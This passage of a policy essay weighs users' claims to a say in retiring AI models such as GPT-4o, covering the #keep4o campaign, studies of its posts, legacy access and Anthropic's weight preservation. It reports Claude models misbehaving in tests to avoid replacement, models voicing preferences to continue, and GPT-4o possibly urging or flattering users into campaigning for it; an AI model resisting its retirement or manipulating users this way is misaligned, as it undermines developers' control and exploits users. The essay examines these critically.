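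Supporters of giving users a real say cite users' reliance on the model, their stake in the decision, their knowledge of how the model behaves and their right to a fair hearing. These reasons support different demands, so a good reason to give users two months' warning may not be a reason to let them stop a retirement.

### Reliance that the company encouraged

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated a warm, talkative assistant, and Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an operating system. The #keep4o movement argues that people who made GPT-4o part of their work and private lives were using it as OpenAI intended. Altman had also promised subscribers "plenty of notice", as TechBriefly recalled in *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) when the final retirement came.

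Some users had put a lot of work into using these models. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes someone who treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". In *Open Letter to AI about its recent changes*, on OpenAI's forum, another user described months of projects that depended on ChatGPT keeping track of earlier work, which "your system repeatedly assured us it provided". If that assurance came from the chatbot, OpenAI may never have promised this, but it's hard to blame a customer for believing the product's own description of what it can do.

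Suppose a landlord encourages a tenant to fit a new kitchen, then ends the lease with two weeks' notice. The tenant has a grievance even if the lease allowed this, and the grievance is stronger the more the landlord encouraged the work. It gives the tenant a claim to more time, and perhaps some money, but not to ownership of the flat.

Defenders of fixed criteria can reply that protecting people who rely on a model encourages more people to rely on one, just as protecting houses on a flood plain encourages more people to build there. But in the flood plain example, the government had announced that it would not protect the houses, whereas OpenAI was selling access to the model people came to rely on. A developer that wants people to depend less on one model could announce on launch day how long the model will be available.

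OpenAI already accepts the reliance argument for organisations. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* states that organisations whose "workflows rely on a previous model" can switch on older models for a limited transition period. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, individual subscribers lost GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, but business and education customers could keep using it in custom GPTs until 3 April. A university department therefore got seven more weeks than a self-employed novelist who might have depended on the model just as much. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) points out that large organisations can often protect themselves through contracts and technical resources, while individuals and small firms usually can't.

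### A claim to be heard

A person might deserve a say in a model's retirement even if nobody encouraged them to rely on it. According to the all-affected principle in political philosophy, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Warren (2017) gives the intuition behind this principle in *The All Affected Interests Principle*: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life."

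Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian that what touches all must be approved by all. They illustrate it with a novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The weather improves in some countries and worsens in others, and nobody abroad has any democratic means of influencing him.

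A more traditional theory holds that people deserve political rights because governments can coerce them. OpenAI can't coerce its customers, so this theory gives them no claim to a say. The all-affected principle instead bases that claim on how decisions affect people, and most contributors to Fung and Gray's book extend the principle to companies.

The all-affected principle can easily justify giving too many people a say, though. A bakery affects its customers when it stops making their favourite loaf, but few people think those customers should get a vote on it. Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its best-known modern form, recognised this problem. He mentioned a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. One way to limit the principle is to count only some interests. Warren's *Equity, Social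 Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties it to people's essential interests in developing themselves and running their own lives. On that test, someone who used GPT-4o to cope with a disability at work has a serious claim, but someone who finds the new model a bit less funny does not.

The principle also helps people who never campaigned. Subscribers who want OpenAI to spend its money on better models have a stake in the decision, and so do free users. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that the principle also excludes people. Someone who signed a petition but never used the model, and isn't otherwise affected by its retirement, would have no claim.

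Fung and Gray count voting as a form of influence, along with the right to speak at a council meeting and rules that require decision-makers to review how their choices will affect other people. The principle therefore gives dependent users a good case for some influence over a retirement, but little guidance on how much.

### What users know that tests miss

A benchmark measures how well a model performs on the tasks its designers chose. Platformer noted after the August 2025 revolt that, for most of its history, the AI industry had judged new models largely by benchmark scores and paid less attention to the work and companionship their release might disrupt. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company drew on user feedback to update GPT-5.3 Instant and fix problems of tone and conversational flow that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

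Wu argues that developers know how a model operates, while users know what they do with it and how a change affects that. For example, users noticed the rerouting of September 2025 before OpenAI acknowledged it. The organisers of the petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* report that they asked OpenAI's support service whether the rerouting was a bug and learned that it was expected behaviour. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on the "Extended" setting and took 25 days to fix it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the mistake, but people who used that setting every day were well placed to notice.

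A developer could collect all this knowledge through a complaints form without giving users any power, so someone who favours fixed criteria can accept most of the argument. The argument also gives developers a reason to ask users early. If a company plans to retire a model once its replacement passes a set of tests, it needs to hear from users before it writes the tests. Otherwise it may never learn that some of them use the old model to plan meals around an illness.

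Users' knowledge is limited too. They can compare the old model with the new one for their own purposes, but they can't observe whether the switch helped most other people. They also can't easily tell how they would have fared without the old model.

### Disbelief and prejudice

Campaigners also complain that nobody believes them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* opened by calling GPT-4o's mourners "the saddest people you know". The #keep4o movement alleges that an OpenAI employee asked ChatGPT for a "sentiment evaluation" of a paying subscriber and published the result, which described the subscriber as "frustrated, dismissive, and resentful".

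Philosophers call what they have in mind testimonial injustice. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses the term for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her with a remark about "female intuition". He wrongs her as someone capable of knowing things, and he fails to learn who killed his son.

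Disbelieving someone isn't always an injustice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks a man up online, wrongly concludes that he is a medical doctor and so gives little weight to his views on ethics, which is in fact his subject. Her mistake is innocent. Hearers should match their beliefs to the evidence, so whether GPT-4o's defenders suffer an injustice depends on what they claim. If a novelist reports that the new model keeps losing track of her plot, her fondness for the old one is a poor reason to doubt her, and anyone can check. But one testimonial in the campaign's press release credits GPT-4o with ending five years of irritable bowel syndrome in two weeks, and a reader can doubt that without prejudice. It would be unjust to doubt the novelist because of that testimonial, on the assumption that people who get attached to chatbots can't report accurately on anything.

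*Testimonial injustice and prescriptive credibility deficits* (2020) describes a related form of injustice that may fit better, in which people lose credibility because they defy expectations about how someone like them should behave. An adult who confides in software defies a common expectation about where adults find friends. Doubting someone for that reason is a far milder wrong than the one in Fricker's main example, where the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* convicts a black man against clear evidence. It is also harder to identify when users say the model is good for them, because a model that flatters people may have influenced that belief. A developer can then doubt them because of the model's behaviour rather than out of contempt.

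Like any witness, these users have a right to a fair hearing. That doesn't give them a right to decide the verdict.

### Lai's study of the first protest

Two researchers have tried to measure what the campaigners were saying. Lai, at Syracuse University, collected every English post on X with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and brought it back. Two people read all 1,482 posts, which came from 381 accounts, and recorded which of ten themes appeared in each.

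About 13% of the posts showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning that the writer relied on the model for work or other practical purposes, and 27% showed emotional attachment. About 6% showed both. The 13% figure overstates how many posts were about work, because only 55 posts (3.7%) were about productivity. Most of the rest of the 13% were in "personal relevance", the category for people who felt that the model respected, validated or understood them. More than half of all the posts fitted none of the ten themes, which is unsurprising for short messages. Someone who wrote only "bring it back" may still have depended on GPT-4o for a living.

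Lai also asked whether losing the choice of model turned personal grievances into demands about rights. Lai used a computer to search the posts for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option" or "forced", and for rights language, such as "democracy" and "consent". Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. The difference for the language of grief and friendship was smaller, 19.3% against 13.4%, and could be due to chance.

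This fits the idea that people object to how a company makes a decision as well as to the result, but the evidence is thin. Judging by the published percentages, the search found only about 83 posts mentioning lost choice. It caught about a tenth of the posts that human readers thought were about lost choice, so roughly 600 of them ended up in the comparison group. Lai meant to keep the two lists of phrases separate, but one includes "removed without consent" and the other includes "consent", so the search may have counted some posts under both lists because of a single phrase.

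The evidence is weaker still for the most striking figure, that 16 of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording (51.6%) used the language of rights. Even if those posts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 68%. They may well not be independent, since ten accounts wrote 28.1% of the whole sample. Lai calls the result suggestive. In its press release, the #keep4o movement calls the uprising "mathematically predictable" and claims that users who lose their choice are twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai's data can't show that, because everyone in the sample had already used the campaign's hashtag.

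### Wu's study of eight months of posts

In August 2026, Wu, an independent researcher, published a much larger study of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. The posts date from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes the final retirement. Of the posts, 57,419 were clear enough to classify, and 27,560 made a specific demand. A post could count towards up to three of the demands below.

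| Demand | Posts | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability from the company, such as explanations and answers | 12,748 | 46% |
| Access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42% |
| An end to rerouting and other interference with the model's behaviour | 5,746 | 21% |
| User control over the choice of model | 5,463 | 20% |
| An end to stigma | 3,563 | 13% |
| Rights and welfare of users or AI | 3,371 | 12% |
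| A fair transition, including notice and an adequate replacement | 3,203 | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 976 | 4% |
| Other specific demands | 377 | 1% |
| Compensation or other redress | 311 | 1% |

Of the posts that demanded something, 58% did not ask for access to GPT-4o. Wu concludes that the movement was about more than a preference for an old model. This conclusion has some merit, but Wu's rules for classifying posts ignored hashtags, and every post in the sample carried one that means "keep 4o". A post that accused OpenAI of lying and included the hashtag would count only as a demand for accountability, even though its writer presumably wanted the model back too.

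Wu separately classified the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way the model talked, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an adequate substitute. Only 11% described personalised help or a history of working together. Both studies suggest that campaigners wrote more about attachment than about disrupted work.

GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, did the classifying, and Wu has only begun to check it. In one test, a human reader and a panel of five AI models independently sorted the reasons in 200 posts. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the human and the panel's majority scored between 0.52 and 0.80 on the six main reasons. That is acceptable for a rough picture. But Wu has not yet run the same test on the demands, so nobody knows how reliable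 the 46% and 42% figures are.

There is another reason to treat the percentages as rough. In May 2026, three months before Wu's study appeared, the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a case file that analyzed exactly 61,846 posts from the same eight months. The campaign and Wu probably used the same data, which suggests some link between them. But the campaign counted 2,551 posts complaining that replacements had failed, while Wu counted 6,448 that gave the lack of an equivalent as a reason. If the posts are the same, sorting them differently more than doubled the count.

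### People who did not post

Even perfect sorting would leave out almost all GPT-4o users. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% works out at between 114,000 and 800,000 people choosing GPT-4o each day in early 2026. If every account in Wu's sample had belonged to a different one of these people, the campaigners would have made up between 0.8% and 5.5% of them.

The others may have been content with the newer models, or they may have left ChatGPT without saying so. Some perhaps lost more than the campaigners did and were too embarrassed to write about it in public. Neither study can separate these groups, and collecting more posts would not help. A developer would learn more by inviting 1,000 randomly chosen users of the old model to answer a few questions. If they all replied, the result would be accurate to within about three percentage points, whether the model had a hundred thousand users or ten million.

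Silent users can lose out even if nobody is prejudiced against them, because a company's attention is scarce. Staff who spend the week reading the campaign's posts are not finding out what everyone else thinks. By contrast, Fricker argues that credibility isn't scarce, since believing one person more need not mean believing another less.

### From notice to a veto

"A real say" can mean several things, and campaigners often ask for all of them at once. The demands below are ordered from the easiest for a developer to accept to the hardest.

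| Demand | What the developer would have to do | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announce the date early enough for people to adapt | The old model uses up money and computing power for a few more weeks |
| Reasons | Explain the decision, with figures that outsiders can interpret | Almost none |
| A workable replacement | Show that people can still do what they used the old model for | Retirement waits if the new model falls short |
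| Consultation | Ask affected users before deciding, and respond to what they say | Some delay, and a risk that organised users crowd out the rest |
| A veto | Keep the model until its users agree to lose it | The company may have to run an expensive or faulty model indefinitely |

Users' reliance on a model is enough to justify giving them notice that it will be retired or retrained. The case for also giving them reasons rests mostly on their claim to be heard, because people can't contest a decision that nobody has explained.

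A workable replacement has to stay available as well as perform well. OpenAI had recommended two models to GPT-4o's users, saying their feedback had shaped both. It withdrew one of them, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had followed that recommendation and moved to GPT-5.1 had to move again.

Consultation goes further because it happens while the company can still change its mind. OpenAI did something similar in September 2025, when it revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, partly on the basis of public input. It could also ask users of an ageing model which tasks the replacement must handle, or what they would want a retrained version to keep. For this to be more than a courtesy, OpenAI would have to publish what it heard and explain why it did or didn't act on it.

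Google, like OpenAI, has faced these demands. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, posted on a Google forum, makes much the same complaint about the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also reports that the #Keep4o movement has made a submission to the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so some campaigners are now asking governments for a say too.

### Should a vocal minority bind everyone?

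The petition to keep GPT-4o passed 22,000 signatures, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. That is about one signature for every 36,000 of the 800 million weekly users. It seems unfair for so few people to determine what a company does for everyone else.

This is a good reason not to give users a veto, but it hardly justifies denying them advance notice. A tenant is entitled to notice whether or not the neighbours sign a petition, and a user who has built a business around a model has the same claim however many others are in the same position. The claim to an explanation doesn't depend on the size of a campaign either, so a developer could grant both notice and an explanation without abandoning fixed criteria.

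A weaker version of the demand for a workable replacement is still defensible. A company can reasonably test the new model on the main things people did with the old one and help them switch to it. It can't reproduce every quality that every user liked, and if it had to, a single dissatisfied user could block a retirement.

Consulting users is still defensible if the developer chooses whom to ask. An open comment page would mostly reach people who are already campaigning, so the developer should invite a random sample of the model's users, along with people who report a serious dependence that staff can check. It should also ask some users who would benefit from the retirement. If the model is dangerous, the developer may have to act first and consult users afterwards.

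A defender of the veto could answer that counting heads is itself unfair. Suppose 20 users would each lose 50 units of wellbeing from a retirement and 980 would each gain half a unit. In an ordinary vote the retirement wins by 980 to 20, although it does more than twice as much harm as good. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that would weight each person's vote by their stake in the decision. If $s_i$ is what person $i$ stands to gain or lose, their share of the vote is

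$$w_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The 20 would then have 1,000 units of stake against 490, and the model would stay. But somebody has to measure the stakes, and if users report their own, anyone who wants to win has a reason to exaggerate.

Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca, which gives everyone the same total number of votes to divide among decisions as they like. With ten votes each, the 20 could cast 200 votes to save their model, and they would win if the others cast fewer than 200 against them. People who exaggerate how much they care about one decision would have fewer votes left for later ones, but that would do little to deter someone who cares about only one model.

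Better voting rules would still leave out people who don't use the model. If the model gives dangerous advice, it may also harm users' relatives or strangers, and the all-affected principle gives those people a claim to a say too. So even that principle, which seems the most favourable to a collective veto by users, doesn't support one.

Some of the people whose posts Wu counted under user control want only to keep using the old model themselves while everyone else moves on. That would bind the company without directly binding other users, and how reasonable it is depends largely on what it costs to keep an old model running for a few people.

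## The case for retiring a model while keeping it available

A developer can remove a model from its main product, so that new customers never see it, and still let the people who depend on it keep using it. Supporters of this compromise expect it to end much of the conflict. OpenAI mainly wants a short menu and fewer models to maintain, while many of GPT-4o's defenders don't mind which model everyone else uses. Keeping retired models available would also make fixed criteria for retirement easier to accept, since users would lose less when a model met them.

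The effect of retiring a model depends on what the developer does with the model's file. The developer could keep it in storage where nobody can use it, publish it for anyone to copy, or do something in between.

| What the developer offers | What users get | Main cost, and who pays it | Main risk, and who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Nothing yet, but the model could return | Secure storage; the developer | Theft of a dangerous model; the public |
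| Export of conversations and settings | A record to take to another model | The work of moving; users | Leaks of intimate conversations; users |
| Longer notice | A few more weeks or months | Chips and staff for that time; the developer | A faulty model does harm for longer; its users |
| Legacy access, paid or restricted | The model itself, while the offer lasts | Chips and staff indefinitely; the developer or those who pay for access | Harm continues among the most attached; those users and people close to them |
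| Fixed API versions | The model without the rest of ChatGPT | Chips and staff; the developer, and programmers through fees | Weaker safeguards; the people who use the programmers' apps |
| Released weights | A copy that nobody can take away | Lost trade secrets for the developer; chips for whoever runs the model | Nobody can recall it; everyone |

### What the options cost

Storing a retired model is cheap. *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition, estimates that GPT-4o has between 200 and 500 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, even the higher figure comes to one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the file secure costs more, but a developer has to secure its newer models anyway.

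Exporting conversations is easy too, but a transcript doesn't let users keep talking to the model. The petition's organisers promise guides to building substitutes from open models, but their beginner's version has 7 billion parameters, and they estimate that GPT-4o is roughly 30 to 70 times as large.

Serving a model costs much more than storing its weights because it occupies expensive chips. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, staff also have to keep the old model working as the company's other systems change. He adds that the company has to either keep a copy running constantly or load one whenever somebody asks, which is slow and still expensive. He says he doesn't know the amounts, even to within a factor of ten.

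Suppose, for illustration, that these costs come to $5 million a year for one model. Two extra months of notice would cost about $830,000. Permanent access would cost each user about $4 a month if 100,000 people paid for it, or about $208 a month if only 2,000 did. At least 114,000 people a day were choosing GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it, so paid access might well have been affordable. It would probably not be affordable for a model with only a few thousand people who wanted it, unless they accepted slow or unreliable service.

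Charging for access would also show which campaigners value the model enough to pay for it, which a petition can't do. But it would favour richer users, and people who have become dependent on a model might pay the most.

OpenAI already offers developers something similar. It says they may "in some cases" be able to rent dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and invites them to contact its sales team. That could suit a company with a large budget, but is unlikely to suit a novelist with a $20 subscription.

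A fixed API version is a dated copy of a model whose weights don't change, so it also protects its users from retraining. ChatGPT users had no such protection when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the name in August 2026. The last two text versions of GPT-4o in the API will close on 14 January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT. But using them takes some programming or somebody else's app, so *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from February 2026, asks for a "Legacy Interface" for people who cannot code. Some campaigners also want the version from March 2025, but the two that remain date from August and November 2024.

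Customers who trained their own variants of GPT-4o through the API have even more to lose. OpenAI shuts down those variants along with the base model, so the people who put the most work into GPT-4o lose that work.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* set out the most developed version of this compromise so far. The promise to keep weights also covers models that Anthropic uses heavily internally, and the company will store each model's retirement interview alongside its weights.

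Anthropic gave four reasons for trying to reduce the harm of retiring models. Users lose models they value, and researchers lose models they want to study. Models might have interests that matter morally. Some Claude models also misbehaved to avoid being replaced in tests that used fictional scenarios.

Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called two of these reasons "bizarre science fiction" but was entirely in favour of archiving weights. These views are consistent, because the research value of old models alone justifies a cheap archive. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. Anthropic could fix this by arranging for a trusted organisation to take over the weights.

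Anthropic does not promise to keep every model running, because the cost of doing so rises "roughly linearly" with the number of models. According to its list of models, Anthropic had 18 in service in early December 2026, including two already marked for retirement, and had retired eight since January. Keeping those eight in full service would have raised the number of models in service by 44%, and the cost by about the same proportion if the claim is right. The dates on the list suggest that Anthropic launched 15 of the 18 in 2026. At that pace, a company that never retired a model would add 75 in five years.

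Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, oppose retiring models at all, arguing that retirement is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. They work at Anima Labs, which studies language models and campaigns to preserve them. They point out that Amazon Bedrock customers can pay upfront for dedicated machines, which should need little upkeep from Anthropic, and ask why Anthropic prohibits this for retired models. Anima Labs and another group have also publicly offered to help set up a foundation to share the burden.

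These are good replies to the claim that continued access is unaffordable. Their other example is weaker. They say the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more popular than many later models when Anthropic withdrew it, so withdrawing it saved nothing. But Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and a popular old model uses many chips. Even if the old model earns money, its successor may be a better use of scarce chips. This objection doesn't apply if the customer pays for extra machines, so Anthropic should explain why it won't allow that.

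### Opus 3 and the seven models that followed

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, after giving users six months' notice. It was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Paying subscribers kept access to it, and programmers could apply for API access, which Anthropic said it would grant "liberally". Users attached to Opus 3 therefore lost very little when it was retired.

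By the end of November, Anthropic had retired seven more models, including Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. In its list of retirements, Anthropic mentions no continued access for any of them and warns that requests to retired models fail. This doesn't prove that all access has ended, because the list also omits the special arrangement for Opus 3. But Anthropic adds that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", which suggests that most of them aren't publicly available now.

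Popularity doesn't seem to explain why Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after retiring it but not Sonnet 4.5. *Save Claude Sonnet 4.5* cited petitions with thousands of signatures and users who called the model "a stabilising presence", and Anthropic still retired it on 30 November. The company had described Opus 3 as unusually interesting to study as well as loved, so research value may have made the difference. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic has not said what another model would need to be kept available.

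Keeping a retired model available is a weaker compromise when the company makes an unexplained exception for that model, because users can't plan around access that is granted once. A company could avoid this with a standard offer, such as two years of slower access to every retired model that enough people commit to paying for.

### Asking the model

Users already pass on what models write about their own retirement. *A letter to Kyle Fish on the retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet*, addressed to an Anthropic researcher who works on model welfare, describes that model's "appeals for continued existence" as persistent across contexts. The developer can instead record a retirement interview. Staff then know what they asked and can compare the answers with those of other models, whereas they may know nothing about the conversation behind a user's excerpt.

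Anthropic first tried the retirement interview with Sonnet 3.6, as the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet is often called. The model was "generally neutral" about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a retiring model, and the company did both. Opus 3 wrote that it was at peace with its retirement but hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. Staff review the essays for Opus 3's newsletter and post them unedited, with "a high bar" for vetoing any.

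Models' answers about their own retirement depend heavily on who asks. Anima Labs has collected 630 interviews on the subject with 14 Claude models, using interviewers of very different dispositions, and reports that all current Claude models prefer to continue and are averse to ending. Anima Labs campaigns against retirements and Anthropic carries them out, so each has a reason to welcome the answer it got. Mowshowitz doubts that either organisation's interviews reveal a model's "real" preferences, since a model adapts to both settings. He favours combining Anthropic's interviews with many outside ones. A developer could then give weight only to preferences that appear whether the interviewer is warm, cold or neutral.

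Before recording Opus 3's reflections, Anthropic told the model how users had responded to it. If a model learns that people love it and then asks for a way to keep reaching them, the users' affection has also influenced the request.

Interviewing a model reduces its influence over its own fate only if staff ignore the appeals that users forward. If staff consider both the interview and the appeals, the model has another way to influence them. Anthropic holds the interview when it is already retiring the model, which limits the effect on that decision, and it doesn't promise to act on the answers. But the Opus 3 interview led to a public newsletter, which gives a retired model a regular way to reach the people most likely to campaign for it.

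Preferences about successors deserve more caution. Anthropic takes "particular care" to record what a model would like for the development of future models. If those preferences influenced training, a model could pass on its traits without any user campaigning. A request for better user support is harmless enough to grant, but staff should treat a model's request that the next model share its character as, at most, a suggestion to test.

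In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to making policy with a model's reactions in mind. He argues that if a company has to preserve weights because a model might otherwise do something dangerous, it should never have built and released that model. This is a strong argument against keeping a model in service out of fear. It is weaker against keeping a cheap archive that researchers want anyway, and Haggstrom takes the research and welfare reasons for preservation seriously.

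### The campaign for GPT-4o's weights

OpenAI has made no comparable promise about GPT-4o, and its page on retirements doesn't cover what happens to the weights afterwards. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asked for a clear policy on this. *Save GPT-4o* asks for the weights themselves, under a non-commercial research licence. In July 2026, according to 量子位, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that also permits commercial use. If OpenAI was still undecided, the coalition wanted it at least to promise not to delete the model.

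In a proposal of 7 October 2026, BlueBeba asked for GPT-4o's weights but not its training methods, comparing the weights to a cooked dish and the methods to its recipe. The comparison understates the request, because nobody can run the weights without knowing the model's architecture, and competitors could study both. BlueBeba also accused OpenAI of calling the model too outdated to keep but too valuable to share. Both can be true if few people use GPT-4o but its design would still help a rival.

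Releasing the weights is possible. *Open Source GPT-4o* cites xAI, which published the weights of two of its Grok models. A release would help most users only indirectly, because at 500 billion parameters GPT-4o would need about a terabyte of fast memory, far more than a home computer has. They would have to rent it from a hosting company. Fewer people also seem to want a release. By October, *Save GPT-4o* had 472 signatures, against 23,930 for the older petition to keep the model in ChatGPT.

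OpenAI's 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and a medium risk for persuasion. The coalition cites the low ratings to argue that a release would be safe, but persuasion is the more relevant danger for a model that people accuse of manipulating its users.

If a developer released a retired model's weights and later found a serious fault, it could not withdraw the copies. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter, urges the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. But even its signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions may be hard to trace or reverse, according to AskFuzz's *Microsoft, Nvidia urge US support for open AI models*. They reply that defenders need systems as good as the attackers'. This is a reasonable argument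 about cybersecurity, but it has little bearing on a chatbot that flatters lonely people.

量子位 reported on 11 October that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI went ahead with its API shutdown on 23 October. GPT-4o's original May 2024 version is no longer among those awaiting shutdown. OpenAI could publicly promise to keep the weights at almost no cost, and could still decide about access later.

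### When the model itself does harm

Keeping a retired model available is hardest to defend when the developer retired it because it harms or manipulates people, since those who ask to keep it may be the ones it harms. Suppose a million people use a model and it harms 10,000 of them. The developer retires it but lets people apply for legacy access, and 20,000 do, including 6,000 of those it was harming. The developer has moved 98% of all users to a safer model, but only 40% of the users who were being harmed. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the passion of GPT-4o's defenders was evidence of the model's fault. If that is right, the people most in danger would be the most likely to request access.

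Supporters of legacy access can reply that the developer could offer the old model with new safeguards. Regulators have sometimes let a withdrawn drug return for a small group of patients under supervision, and a developer could likewise restrict an old model to adults who already use it. A second model could monitor conversations for signs of crisis, and access could expire unless a check found that the user was doing well.

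Restrictions like these can work when the harm is rare and easy to recognise. If an old model gives dangerous advice about medicines, the developer can send questions about them to a newer model, and a novelist using the old one to plan a book will hardly notice.

Safeguards fail when the harm comes from the quality people want to keep. If a model slowly isolates someone by agreeing with them for months, there may be no single message for a safety system to catch. The developer could train the model to agree less, but the user would then lose much of what made them apply. GPT-4o's defenders already felt that rerouting had taken away part of their model. If the developer charges for access, it would also be making money from people it believes the model is hurting. It should then end access, though perhaps over a few months and with help for current users, since a sudden loss could hurt people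 who rely on the model every day.

If a model's weights are released, whoever runs a copy decides whether to keep these restrictions. A hosting company could remove the crisis checks, and so could a user with enough computing power. A developer that thinks a model manipulates people therefore has a strong reason not to release its weights, even if many people ask for them.

For some models, even storage may be too risky. Haggstrom imagines Anthropic discovering, after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. He thinks keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless, because thieves might steal them or an AI might copy them out. A reader of his article suggested holding such a model in a secure facility with no network connection, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. Anthropic's announcement makes no exception for such cases. Anthropic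 could allow deletion if outside experts agree that the weights are too dangerous to store, and still keep its promise for every model that users simply miss.

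## How much of a campaign is the model's own doing

When people ask a developer to bring back a retired model, the developer would want to know how much of the request comes from them and how much from the model. A campaign is model-amplified if the model's outputs contributed to its messages, its size or the motives behind it. This definition covers both a user who had GPT-4o fix the grammar in a complaint and a user whom GPT-4o persuaded to complain.

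### Polishing, attachment and urging

The model contributes least when it only polishes a user's writing, as when someone who already wants to keep GPT-4o asks it to turn some angry notes into a good letter. The opinion is still the user's own, but the developer can no longer judge from the letter how strongly the user holds it, because a chatbot will write a moving plea even for someone who only slightly prefers the old model.

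A model's ordinary manner can also create the attachment behind a protest, even if the model never mentions its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of several generations of GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The paper itself suggests reading #keep4o as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about what the new models could do. But attachment doesn't prove that anything went wrong, since people also get attached to good teachers.

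A model would come closest to campaigning for itself if it told users that its retirement was wrong and suggested that they protest.

| The model's contribution | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Without help with drafting, about as many people protest, but they write worse letters | Many users had no opinion until they asked the model for one |
| Attachment | People randomly given a warmer version protest more, even if it never mentions retirement | Users of warm and plain versions protest equally often |
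| Urging | In conversation logs, the model brings up protesting and the user then protests | The user brings it up first, or the two never discuss it |

The wording of a protest is poor evidence for any of these, since all three could produce the same letter.

### "Clearly written by 4o"

The best-known testimony comes from a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts on X as roon. In August 2025, days after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, he wrote that he had received quite a few private messages asking for its return and that "many of the messages are clearly written by 4o". He found this "a bit hair raising". A Bluesky thread, *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*, reproduces his posts.

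He didn't say how many messages there were or explain how he recognised GPT-4o as their author. GPT-4o had a distinctive style, so he may well have been right about many of them, but he wasn't neutral. In November 2025 he called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon, as Wu records.

Another user replied to roon that the scary thing was that GPT-4o hadn't written the messages. The reply may have been a joke, but people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day could plausibly start to write like it. Many of the people asking for GPT-4o back also no longer had access to it, though some did, such as programmers using the API and subscribers who had just regained it. The others could have used GPT-5 or a rival chatbot to write messages that looked much the same to roon, and GPT-4o would have had no part in writing those.

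Even if GPT-4o wrote every one of the messages, users asking it to polish their words would explain that as well as the model urging them to write. People who use ChatGPT for all their letters would naturally use it for this one. Some may also have needed it to translate, since the posts Wu collected were in 38 languages.

### The missing figure

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what share of #keep4o posts AI wrote. Lai kept posts from automated accounts in the sample, and Wu classified the arguments posts made, but neither reports how many posts were AI-written.

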